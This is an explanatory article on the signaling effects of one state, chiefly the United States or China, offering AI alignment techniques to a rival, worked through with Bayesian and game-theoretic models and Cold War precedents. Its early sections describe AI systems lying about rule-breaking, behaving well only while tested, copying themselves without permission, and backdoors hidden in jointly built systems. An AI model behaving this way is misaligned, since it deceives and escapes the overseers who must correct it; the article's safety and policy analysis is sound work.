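# Signaling effects of offering AI alignment techniques to a strategic rival

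## What a rival can learn from an offer of alignment techniques

An alignment technique is a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for testing whether it does. Companies and government institutes develop these techniques mostly for their own systems, but a state might offer some to a rival because a system that escapes human control can do damage across borders. The rival then has a method it can use or ignore. It also learns that the other state chose to make the offer, from which it may infer friendly intentions, alarm or a trick.

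The United States and China are the obvious pair of rivals. Together they account for most of the world's progress in AI, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). They compete openly, and President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September 2026 they began official AI talks, the first under their trade consultation mechanism according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. The messages since the September talks have been mixed, and an official in Beijing would have to decide how much weight to give each. After a summit in Shenzhen in November,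 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a single interview that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The techniques, and why a state might want its rival to have them

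In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards answers that the second model scores highly.

A test for deceptive behavior does not change the system. Evaluators set up a situation in which a false report would help the system reach its assigned goal. For example, the system may have broken a rule to finish a task and now has to describe what it did. The evaluators then compare its description with the log. The test can fail because a capable system may recognize it and behave well only while it lasts.

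Interpretability tools examine a system's internal computation, so evaluators don't have to rely only on what the system says. In a simple version, researchers record a network's internal numbers while it processes true and false statements, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier also works on statements it wasn't trained on, evaluators have some evidence, independent of the system's output, about whether the system is asserting something it internally represents as false.

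Some of these methods, such as RLHF, make a system more useful as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance. When a rival's AI becomes more capable in this way, the gain is called capability spillover. Tests raise a different worry, because an evaluation of whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon may contain information that no government wants to give a competitor.

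Governments worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. They broadly agree that it must not happen. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Chinese President Xi Jinping, at the White House in September, spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control". But the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) wrote in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks, that the two sides still had to work out which model behaviors count as serious loss of control. If one state offers protection against loss of control before they have agreed on a definition, its rival is left unsure which behaviors the offer is meant to prevent.

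A state has selfish reasons to want a rival's AI to stay controllable. A system that copies or improves itself without permission would not stay within one country's borders, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that techniques against those behaviors could be worth sharing if they lower global risk and reveal nothing sensitive. The victim of a cyberattack by a runaway system could also mistake it for one that somebody ordered. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares cooperation on AI safety to US-Soviet cooperation on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. RAND still thinks it may be safer to limit cooperation with China to risk management protocols and incident reporting, rather than technical matters, since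 help with safety can also improve capabilities.

### Four acts that people call sharing

Officials and researchers use the word "sharing" for acts that leave a rival with quite different evidence.

If a laboratory or institute publishes a technique, the rival's engineers can read every step and run the code. They learn a great deal about the method but less about the publisher's attitude towards their country, because allies, students and companies get the same file. Publication shows that the publisher does not mind the rival having the technique, but leaves open whether the publisher wants the rival to use it.

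A government that describes a method in talks is addressing a particular rival. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At such a meeting, the rival can see whom the other side sent, how senior they are, and which questions they answer or avoid, but not whether the method works or whether the other side uses it at home.

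A rival that receives working tools or know-how, such as a test suite, a trained classifier or a visiting engineer, can test whether they help with its own models. It can also see that the sender gave away something it could have kept. But it also has to consider what else the tools might do, and whether getting help with them would expose weaknesses in its own systems.

When two states develop a method jointly, each sees over several months how good the other's people are, what they hold back, and whether they still turn up after a political quarrel. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that agree on a goal and pursue it separately, and reserve "collaboration" for joint effort. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the AI safety institutes of two allies, the United States and Britain. Collaboration would be riskier for rivals. The same researchers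 warn that one partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built system for checking compliance with an agreement, and later use it to feign compliance.

### How an offer becomes evidence

A signal is an observable act that another party uses to infer something it cannot see, such as intentions. Scholars of international relations call a state's hidden characteristics its "type". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) focus on how much the United States would want to use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten the survival of other countries. Two types are enough for most purposes: a benign state, which is content with mutual security, and a dominance-seeking state, which wants superiority. A rival that cannot tell which type it faces has reason to prepare for the dominance-seeking one, and Patell and Guest think those preparations could go as far as preventive war.

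Cheap talk is a statement that any sender could make equally easily, usually at no cost, so it proves little by itself. Private diplomatic assurances are the standard example. A costly signal is believable because an insincere sender would find it too costly to send. Patell and Guest borrow the classic example from the political scientist James Fearon, in which a government mobilizes troops in a crisis. Mobilizing is expensive, so a government that does it probably cares about the outcome. But even a very costly signal doesn't distinguish sincere senders from insincere ones if both would willingly send it.

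Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change in belief. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how likely the observation was overall. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

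Suppose that 60 percent of the used cars in a town are sound. Owners of sound cars agree to an inspection by the buyer's mechanic 80 percent of the time, and owners of faulty cars 20 percent of the time. Sound cars whose owners agree then make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of all the cars, and faulty cars whose owners agree make up 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If a seller agrees, the probability that the car is sound rises from 60 percent to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 percent, before the mechanic has looked at it. Now suppose that the seller only says the car runs beautifully, and that 95 percent of owners of either kind say so. The probability stays at 60 percent, because this cheap talk is equally likely whether the car is sound or faulty.

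Repeated cheap talk can still influence a rival's beliefs. Patell and Guest argue that if American officials keep stressing the same goals over a long period, a rival may shift somewhat towards a benign interpretation. By Bayes' rule, that shift is justified only if a government seeking dominance would be less likely than a benign one to keep up the message. This seems plausible over years of contact, but much less so at a single summit.

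### Good intent, fear or manipulation

A rival that takes an offer of alignment techniques as a sign of good intent may reciprocate by sharing a method of its own or giving a franker account of its accidents. It may also conclude that such an accommodating state will not retaliate, and so take the technique without reciprocating and press harder in other disputes.

A less flattering explanation is that the offering state is afraid, perhaps because it has seen something in its own laboratories and no longer trusts its systems. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that concern rose in both capitals after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack capabilities, in April 2026. An offer made soon after such a release would look like a reaction to it. The rival might respond by checking its own models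 more carefully. It might instead conclude that the other side must be close to something very powerful and start racing, developing AI faster and with less care so as not to fall behind. Or it might decide that the other side is anxious and ask for concessions in return. Looser American controls on chip exports were already among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg.

The rival may also suspect that the offer is meant to slow it down, spy on it or tie it to rules that suit the sender. It would then probably refuse the offer, denounce it in public or ignore it. Beijing's reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows how quickly this suspicion can arise. Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development and for cooperation with China on its pace. ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" and the state-run Global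 Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". A company executive's essay is not a state's offer, and this one also gave critics grounds for suspicion by recommending that the restrictions on chip sales to China continue. Critics could also cite Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, who defended the AI dialogue at a public event in July because it gives Washington a view of China's successes and failures. She asked, in Chow's account, whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

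More than one of these explanations can be true. A frightened state may mean well or may want to dominate, and a single offer changes the rival's opinion on several points at once. The table shows an invented case with four kinds of sender, each with a 25 percent probability before the offer. The trusting rival thinks that a state that seeks dominance and has no worries about its own systems would rarely make such an offer, while the suspicious rival thinks it would do so half the time, as a trick.

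| Sender | Chance of offering (trusting rival's view) | Probability after the offer | Chance of offering (suspicious rival's view) | Probability after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, calm | 0.3 | 21% | 0.3 | 17% |
| Benign, frightened | 0.6 | 43% | 0.6 | 33% |
| Dominance-seeking, calm | 0.1 | 7% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Dominance-seeking, frightened | 0.4 | 29% | 0.4 | 22% |

The trusting rival raises its probability that the sender is benign from 50 to 64 percent, and its probability that the sender is frightened from 50 to 71 percent. The suspicious rival keeps the first at 50 percent but raises the second to 56 percent. With these numbers, suspicion removes all of the reassurance but only part of the signal of fear, which is awkward for a state that made the offer to reassure.

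An offer can have these effects before anyone uses the technique, and even if nobody ever does. A rival may refuse the technique and still think better of the sender, or adopt it, find that it works, and trust the sender no more than before. Using the technique has separate consequences, which may differ from what the sender intended. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that applies nuclear strategy to AI, reports that investment in safety can, paradoxically, increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A sincere offer of a sound technique could therefore reduce a rival's fears about the sender while the technique itself speeds up the rival's deployment.

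## When an offer is believable evidence of good intent

An offer of alignment techniques could be a costly signal even if a sincere state gave up nothing by making it. Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that only a dishonest sender has to lose something by sending the signal. Scholars worked out much of the theory for threats, where a government wants to look determined. Yoder thinks it is harder to reassure a rival, which means convincing it that one does not intend to attack or dominate it.

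### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilizing troops. Or the leader can tie hands by making it politically damaging to back down later, usually through a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

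A government that values a disputed island at 5 has no reason to spend 8 on a deployment to defend it, so an opponent that sees such a deployment can infer that the island is worth more than 5 to the government. The government can instead tie its hands by vowing to fight. It spends nothing now, but it will lose 8 if it then gives way. Only a bluffer risks that loss, because a government that really will fight won't give way.

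In Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to threaten war convincingly over distant interests.

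Neither method works as well for a promise of restraint. If an American president promised to keep supplying Chinese laboratories with safety tests and then stopped, few voters would be angry. Yoder thinks hawkish publics are common, and cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for broken assurances than for broken threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which audience costs helped make assurances credible, so the evidence is mixed. Allies could also punish a broken promise, but only if they disliked the change of course and could do without the alliance.

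Sunk costs have a different drawback, which is that using them to show restraint makes even a sincere government less safe. If it gives up weapons, the rival or a third country may take advantage. A government that deploys troops to show resolve, by contrast, is also better armed for the war it is prepared to fight. Yoder argues that benign states will therefore often hold back from strong signals, and that dishonest states can easily copy the weak signals benign states do send.

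### Kydd's theory and Gorbachev's concessions

Andrew Kydd developed a theory of reassurance in the article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

*Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) describes the game at the center of the theory. Two states each choose to cooperate or defect. A benign state ranks mutual cooperation first and exploiting a cooperative partner second, while a dominance-seeking state reverses that order. Both kinds rank mutual defection third and being exploited last. Neither state knows the other's ranking, so two benign states may both defect out of caution.

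When two states distrust each other, one can break the deadlock with a gesture that leaves it open to exploitation. A dominance-seeking partner will take advantage, but a benign one will think better of the sender and take a risk in return. Kydd's central result is that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The gesture has to be large enough, because a hostile state might make a small one to gain trust it can exploit later. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over whether suitable gestures exist. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other. Their critics reply that a rational benign state should always be able to find a signal that is risky enough to be credible but not too risky to send.

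Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, and to how American politicians, commentators and editorial writers judged him. In Walsh's account, Gorbachev's 1985 proposals to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles had little effect on American opinion. They required little sacrifice and exposed the Soviet Union to little risk. Opinion shifted, both on the left and among conservatives such as President Ronald Reagan, after Gorbachev accepted the American demand to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut conventional forces unilaterally and let anti-Communist revolutions in eastern Europe succeed.

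The missile talks suggest how much a state may have to give up for its offer to be believable. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to agreements on strategic arms and missile defense, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), and he later agreed to eliminate the newly deployed Oka missile too. Under the treaty signed that December, the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, according to the Center for History and New Media. Losing those missiles would have mattered more to a Soviet leadership that still hoped to intimidate western Europe than to one that had abandoned that aim.

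There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this case. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so a leader with the old ambitions might have made some of the same cuts to save money, though the loss of eastern Europe is harder to explain that way. Scholars also dispute whether the Americans became confident of Soviet intentions or stayed uncertain about them. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on the years 1985 to 1990, examines the historical record on this question. Kydd concludes in the book that Cold War suspicions were mostly well founded because the Soviet Union did not deserve to be trusted, and does not regard mistrust as a misunderstanding that the right gesture will always clear up.

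Walsh points out that even a convinced government may not reciprocate. The United States readily agreed to restructure NATO in ways that reassured Moscow, but it offered little economic aid, because President George H. W. Bush wanted to give less than congressional Democrats did and could block them. An offer of alignment techniques could likewise persuade the rival's technical experts but not its security officials.

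Gorbachev's concessions also reduced what the Soviet military could do, whereas sharing most alignment techniques would not weaken the state that offers them. In *International Security*, Keren Yarhi-Milo describes the view that a unilateral arms cut is informative because it changes what a state can do in a war, and so what it can intend. A state that shares a test for deceptive behavior loses none of its capabilities. In this respect, its offer is more like Reagan's proposal to share missile defenses with Moscow than the destruction of the Oka missiles.

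### Four kinds of cost, with examples from AI

Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later behavior. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever happens next, but bears a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds the other two combinations. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does. Reducible costs fall due immediately, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four mechanisms to AI. The last column of the table adapts them to an offer of alignment techniques.

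| Cost | When the sender pays | Example in CSET's brief | Possible version in an offer to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | A public promise to send updated tests for five years |
| Sunk | At once, in any case | Large investments in testing facilities | A testing facility built for the rival's engineers |
| Installment | Later, in any case | Sustained verification of AI systems | Yearly pay for staff who maintain the shared tools |
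| Reducible | At once, with some of it recoverable | Investment in more interpretable models | Models redesigned so that the rival can inspect them, which also makes faults easier to find |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Spending a token sum on a testing facility may therefore be no more credible than giving a speech.

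Public promises about AI have so far bound those who made them rather loosely. The American company Anthropic built much of its reputation on safety commitments and then amended a core one as competition grew, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". A state can face worse consequences than a company for breaking its word, but a rival that followed the episode would want to know who could impose them on the sender.

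Patell and Guest are pessimistic about most of the list in the extreme case they study, an overwhelming American advantage in AI. While building that advantage, a dominance-seeking United States would have more to gain from keeping its rivals calm than a benign one would, because it could exploit its dominance afterwards. It would therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a benign state would accept. Audience costs might not deter it either, since a country that powerful could stop caring what others think of it.

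They are more hopeful about reducible costs, provided that a state can recover the money only by showing restraint. They suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. CSET's example of interpretable models doesn't meet this condition, because a dominance-seeking state also benefits from understanding its own systems and so recovers the investment as easily as a benign state does.

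### A worked model of an offer

The conflict between shared interest and credibility is easiest to see with numbers, which here are invented. The rival starts with a probability of 0.3 that the offering state is benign, and has to choose between restraint and racing. Restraint is worth 4 to the rival if the other state is benign, because both can then develop AI with more care. It is worth minus 6 if the other state seeks dominance, because the rival falls behind a state that will use the advantage. Racing is worth 0. If the rival's probability that the state is benign is q, the value of restraint is

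4q − 6(1 − q) = 10q − 6

which is above zero only if q is greater than 0.6. At 0.3 restraint is worth minus 3, and the rival races.

The offering state gains S from a safer rival if it shares the technique, whatever the rival thinks of it. It gains another 3 if the rival trusts it, which here means that the rival responds with restraint. Sharing costs a benign state 4 and a dominance-seeking state 7. A state that makes no offer gets 0. If t is the probability that the rival trusts a state that makes an offer, then offering is worth

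S + 3t − 4 to a benign state

S + 3t − 7 to a dominance-seeking state

Suppose first that S = 2 and the rival trusts any state that offers. A benign state would get 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 from offering, so it offers. A dominance-seeking state would get 2 + 3 − 7 = −2, so it does not. Only benign states offer, so the rival is right to trust them, and nobody has a reason to behave differently. An offer raises the rival's probability that the state is benign from 0.3 to 1. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of state act differently.

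The states might still fail to reach it. If the rival treated every offer as a trick, a benign state would expect a payoff of 2 − 4 = −2 from offering, so it would not offer either. But a dominance-seeking state loses by offering even when the rival believes the offer, so a rival that reasoned this through would have no reason to suspect a trick.

At S = 8, both benign and dominance-seeking states make the offer out of self-interest. Even if the rival never trusts anyone, the offer is worth 8 − 4 = 4 to a benign state and 8 − 7 = 1 to a dominance-seeking one. By Bayes' rule, the rival's probability that the sender is benign therefore stays at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, and the rival races.

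The case of S = 5 is messier. If the rival trusted every offer, both types would profit from making one. An offer would then prove nothing, and the rival would be wrong to trust it. If the rival trusted no offers, a benign state would still gain 1 by making one while a dominance-seeking state would lose 2, so only benign states would offer and the rival would be wrong to distrust them. The only stable outcome is one in which the rival and the dominance-seeking state are both somewhat unpredictable. The dominance-seeking state has to offer with a probability d that brings the rival exactly to its threshold:

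0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7d) = 0.6, so d = 2/7

And the rival has to trust just often enough that a dominance-seeking state gains nothing and loses nothing by bluffing:

5 + 3t − 7 = 0, so t = 2/3

A benign state always makes the offer, which is worth 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 to it. The probability of an offer is 0.5, with 0.3 coming from benign states and 0.2 from bluffers. A rival that receives an offer is therefore 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent sure that the sender is benign, and at that level of confidence restraint is worth no more to the rival than racing.

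| Sender's gain from a safer rival (S) | Who offers | Probability after an offer that the sender is benign | Chance that the rival responds with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Benign states only | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Benign states always, dominance-seeking states 2 times in 7 | 60% | 67% |
| 8 | Both types always | 30% | 0% |

With these costs, only a benign state makes an offer if S is between 1 and 4. Below 1, even a benign state makes no offer. Between 4 and 7, the rival's probability that the sender is benign stays at 0.6 after an offer, but the chance that the rival responds with restraint falls steadily as S rises. Above 7, an offer carries no information about the sender's type.

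So the more a state gains from its rival's safety, the weaker its offer is as evidence of good intent. This is a problem because self-interest is the usual argument for sharing, and probably the one a government would use at home. A president who tells Congress that safer Chinese systems protect American cities is also telling Beijing that S is large. Patell and Guest make a similar point about government spending on getting AI models to follow their specifications. Developers and governments want that anyway, so the spending alone is weak evidence of restraint.

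A state with a large S can still show good intent if it adds a second measure to the offer. Suppose that at S = 8 it also accepts a limit on itself, which lowers a benign state's payoff by 2 and a dominance-seeking state's by 5. If the rival trusts only states that accept the limit, a benign state gets 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5 by accepting it and 4 by refusing. A dominance-seeking state gets −1 by accepting and 1 by refusing. Both types share the technique either way, so sharing it doesn't affect their choice about the limit. Only the benign state accepts, because the limit lowers its payoff by less than the 3 that trust is worth, while a dominance-seeking state would lose more than 3.

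### Whether dominance-seekers lose more by sharing

The separation at S = 2 depends on the assumption that a dominance-seeking state loses 7 by sharing and a benign one loses only 4. Whether such a gap exists in practice depends on where the losses come from.

An offer can be fairly good evidence of good intent if the technique would also make the rival more capable. A state that wants superiority loses whenever its rival gains capability, whereas a state content with mutual security loses only to the extent that it fears what the rival might do. This difference shrinks if the benign state is very afraid of the rival, and disappears if the technique adds no capability. The safest techniques to share, such as a narrow test for unauthorized self-copying, are therefore likely to be the weakest evidence of good intent. Yoder finds something similar with weapons. If defensive weapons are easy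 to distinguish from offensive ones and also more efficient, a benign state can invest only in defense without sacrificing anything, but many hostile states will do the same, and only the most aggressive will reveal themselves by investing in offense.

Of the losses a state risks by sharing a technique, a shortened lead probably differs most in severity between benign states and those that plan to coerce others. Even a technique that adds no capability can save the rival months of work on its own control problems and let it deploy sooner. A state that planned to use its lead for coercion loses that opportunity, while a benign state loses mainly some commercial advantage and a margin of safety. But the technique has to be recent enough to shorten the lead. A laboratory that is two years ahead can give away last year's methods and stay well ahead, whatever its government intends.

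The rival learns much less about intent from the weaknesses an offer exposes. A set of tests reveals which failures the sender has thought to look for, and perhaps which ones it has found in its own models. Revealing this is embarrassing and possibly dangerous for any state. A dominance-seeking state might lose somewhat more if it meant to threaten others with those models, but a benign state facing an aggressive rival has just as much reason to hide its faults.

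Domestic backlash may even discourage honest offers without deterring dishonest ones. Critics in the legislature will accuse a government of arming a competitor whether or not its offer is sincere. A dominance-seeking leader can privately assure them that the offer is a maneuver, while a sincere leader has to take the criticism.

The model also assumes that trust is worth 3 to both types. If Patell and Guest are right that an aggressive state has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm, the figure for the dominance-seeking state should be higher. Raising it to 6 eliminates the range of S in which offers separate the types. At S = 2, where an offer was conclusive under the original assumption, a dominance-seeking state now bluffs 2 times in 7. The rival trusts an offer 5 times in 6, and an offer leaves it only 60 percent sure that the sender is not seeking dominance. A rival that suspects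 the sender has a great deal to gain from being trusted is therefore right to ask for more than a technique as evidence of good intent.

An offer is also weaker evidence of intent if the state's power or aims may soon change. Yoder points to China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with American-led institutions while it was growing quickly. A China with hostile aims would also have cooperated, to avoid provoking opposition before it was strong, so American observers learned little. Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to an American offer made shortly before an expected leap in AI. Patell and Guest add that a state's type may itself change, through an election or because power alters what its leaders want. They see continued diplomacy as a partial remedy because each round gives the rival new evidence. An offer that a government renews every year, under different leaders, should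 therefore count for more than a single large offer.

Even a sincere offer may reveal only how the sender feels about one subject. Yoder stresses that states can have compatible goals on some issues and incompatible goals on others, and that a hostile state will encourage its rival to generalize from its friendly behavior. A government can sincerely want no AI system anywhere to escape human control and still want to dominate Asia, and its other policies, such as export controls on chips, may suggest that it wants both. Suspicious officials also often discount even costly gestures, so the beliefs in the model are probably an upper limit on how much a distrustful government would trust the sender.

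### Evidence of a common danger

An offer that can't show goodwill may still show that the sender understands a danger both states face. In the model the rival knows S, but a real government would have to guess it. Suppose the rival thinks S is equally likely to be 0.5, if the other government regards runaway AI as science fiction, or 8, if it regards runaway AI as a threat to its own territory. Suppose also that benign and dominance-seeking governments are equally likely to hold either view. Neither type makes an offer when S is 0.5, since even a benign state that the rival trusted would lose 0.5 overall, but both types make one when S is 8. An offer therefore makes the rival certain that the other government takes the danger seriously, but leaves the probability that it is benign at 0.3.

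Patell and Guest note that attention to shared interests can improve a rival's view of American AI development as a whole, even if the rival still fears coercion. A government that expects the rival's accidents to harm it also has good reason to send a technique that works, even if it seeks dominance. The exception is a government that expects to gain more from sabotage, but the rival's engineers can check for sabotage on their own models. The rival can therefore benefit from the technique without believing in American goodwill, as the Soviet Union could from better locks on its warheads. It can reasonably adopt the technique, open a channel for reporting accidents and go on racing.

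The sender may also get most of what it wanted even if the rival doesn't trust it. At S = 8, a benign state that shares its technique with a distrustful rival ends up 4 better off, and trust would have added only 3 more. A government in that position would do well to present its offer as self-protection, which the rival has reason to believe, and to show its good intentions in other ways.

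## How an offer can reveal fear and affect the race

A government that presents its offer as self-protection admits that it sees a danger. The rival may also infer that the government fears its own AI.

Suppose the rival starts with a probability of 0.3 that the other state is frightened of its own systems. It thinks that a frightened state would offer alignment techniques with probability 0.8 and a confident state with probability 0.4, perhaps to set international standards or to please its allies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fear after an offer is

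0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 0.46

If confident states share safety methods routinely, with probability 0.75, the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.765 = 0.31, only slightly above the rival's earlier estimate.

Staying silent also changes the rival's estimate of how likely a state is to be frightened. If confident states make offers only 40 percent of the time, silence lowers that estimate from 0.3 to about 0.13. A government that worries about looking weak therefore has some reason to keep its methods to itself, even if it would gain from a safer rival. If sharing is routine, most of that reason disappears, because silence lowers the estimate only to 0.26.

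Routine sharing helps a government hide its alarm, but it also weakens the signal of goodwill. The calculation is the same, with "benign" in place of "frightened" and "dominance-seeking" in place of "confident". An offer raises the probability that the sender is benign from 0.3 to 0.46 if dominance-seeking states seldom share, but only to 0.31 if they usually do.

The 0.8 figure is the easiest to dispute. A frightened government may keep quiet because it expects an offer to reveal its fear, or because its laboratories have no working methods to share. If frightened states made offers 20 percent of the time and confident ones 40 percent, an offer would lower the probability of fear to 0.18, and the rival would be right to take it as a sign of confidence. An offer of a finished method with good test results fits that interpretation better than a request for help with an unexplained failure.

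### What the sender might be afraid of

A rival that does infer fear may draw different conclusions from it, which give it different reasons to race or hold back. It may conclude that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, or that the sender is about to slow down. It may also conclude that the sender's systems in particular are failing, perhaps because its laboratories trained them badly or in a hurry.

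Suppose the rival values winning the race at 10, a disaster at −30, and holding back at 0. If racing brings a chance w of winning and a chance d of disaster, its expected value is 10w − 30d.

| What the rival believes | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI is more dangerous than it thought | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 |
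| The sender is about to slow down | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

A rival stops racing if it becomes convinced of the general danger, but it has more reason to race if it expects the sender to slow down. If it believes both, racing is worth exactly as much as before the offer. An observer in Washington would see no reaction and might wrongly conclude that Beijing had ignored the message.

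In this example, the rival will accept a one-in-six chance of disaster for an even chance of winning. Real officials might tolerate as much risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

If China believes that American systems are failing, the effect is much like that of an expected American slowdown. If Chinese engineers trace the trouble to American training methods that they don't use, they have no reason to raise their estimate of the danger from Chinese systems. They may also expect the Americans to lose months on repairs, which improves China's chance of winning. But Chinese officials would also have a new worry, because a faulty American system could harm China whether or not China races.

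An expected slowdown can also weaken a rival's incentive to race. The table lists the value of holding back as 0 whatever the sender does, but a state that waits while its competitor sprints usually loses something. Suppose that waiting is worth −4 to the rival if the sender keeps racing and 0 if the sender slows down. The slowdown still raises the value of racing from 2 to 5, but racing's advantage over waiting falls from 6 to 5. How a rival responds to a frightened sender therefore depends partly on whether it was racing to win or to avoid losing.

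### Information about capability

If an offer reveals that the sender fears its own AI, it also suggests that the AI is capable enough to be dangerous. The offer may therefore change what the rival believes about the sender's capability, and formal race models are mostly about this kind of information.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a competitor's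 success as bad as a disaster. When μ is larger, capability has more effect on who wins and reducing safety has less.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If they also know each other's, a close race is dangerous, because the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance. An offer would therefore be dangerous if it revealed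 that the leading state's systems were in trouble and its lead was smaller than everyone had thought.

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also model two states that trade safety against performance, but in their model better performance only makes victory more likely. How much more likely depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. If a small advantage hardly changes the odds, even closely matched states have little to gain from sacrificing safety, and a state that learns it is far behind competes less.

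Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, but nobody had shown it the real numbers, and the Americans built as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure might have prevented the race. They also quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. An offer that reveals real trouble in the sender's program could calm a rival in the same way, if the rival believes it and was racing out of fear.

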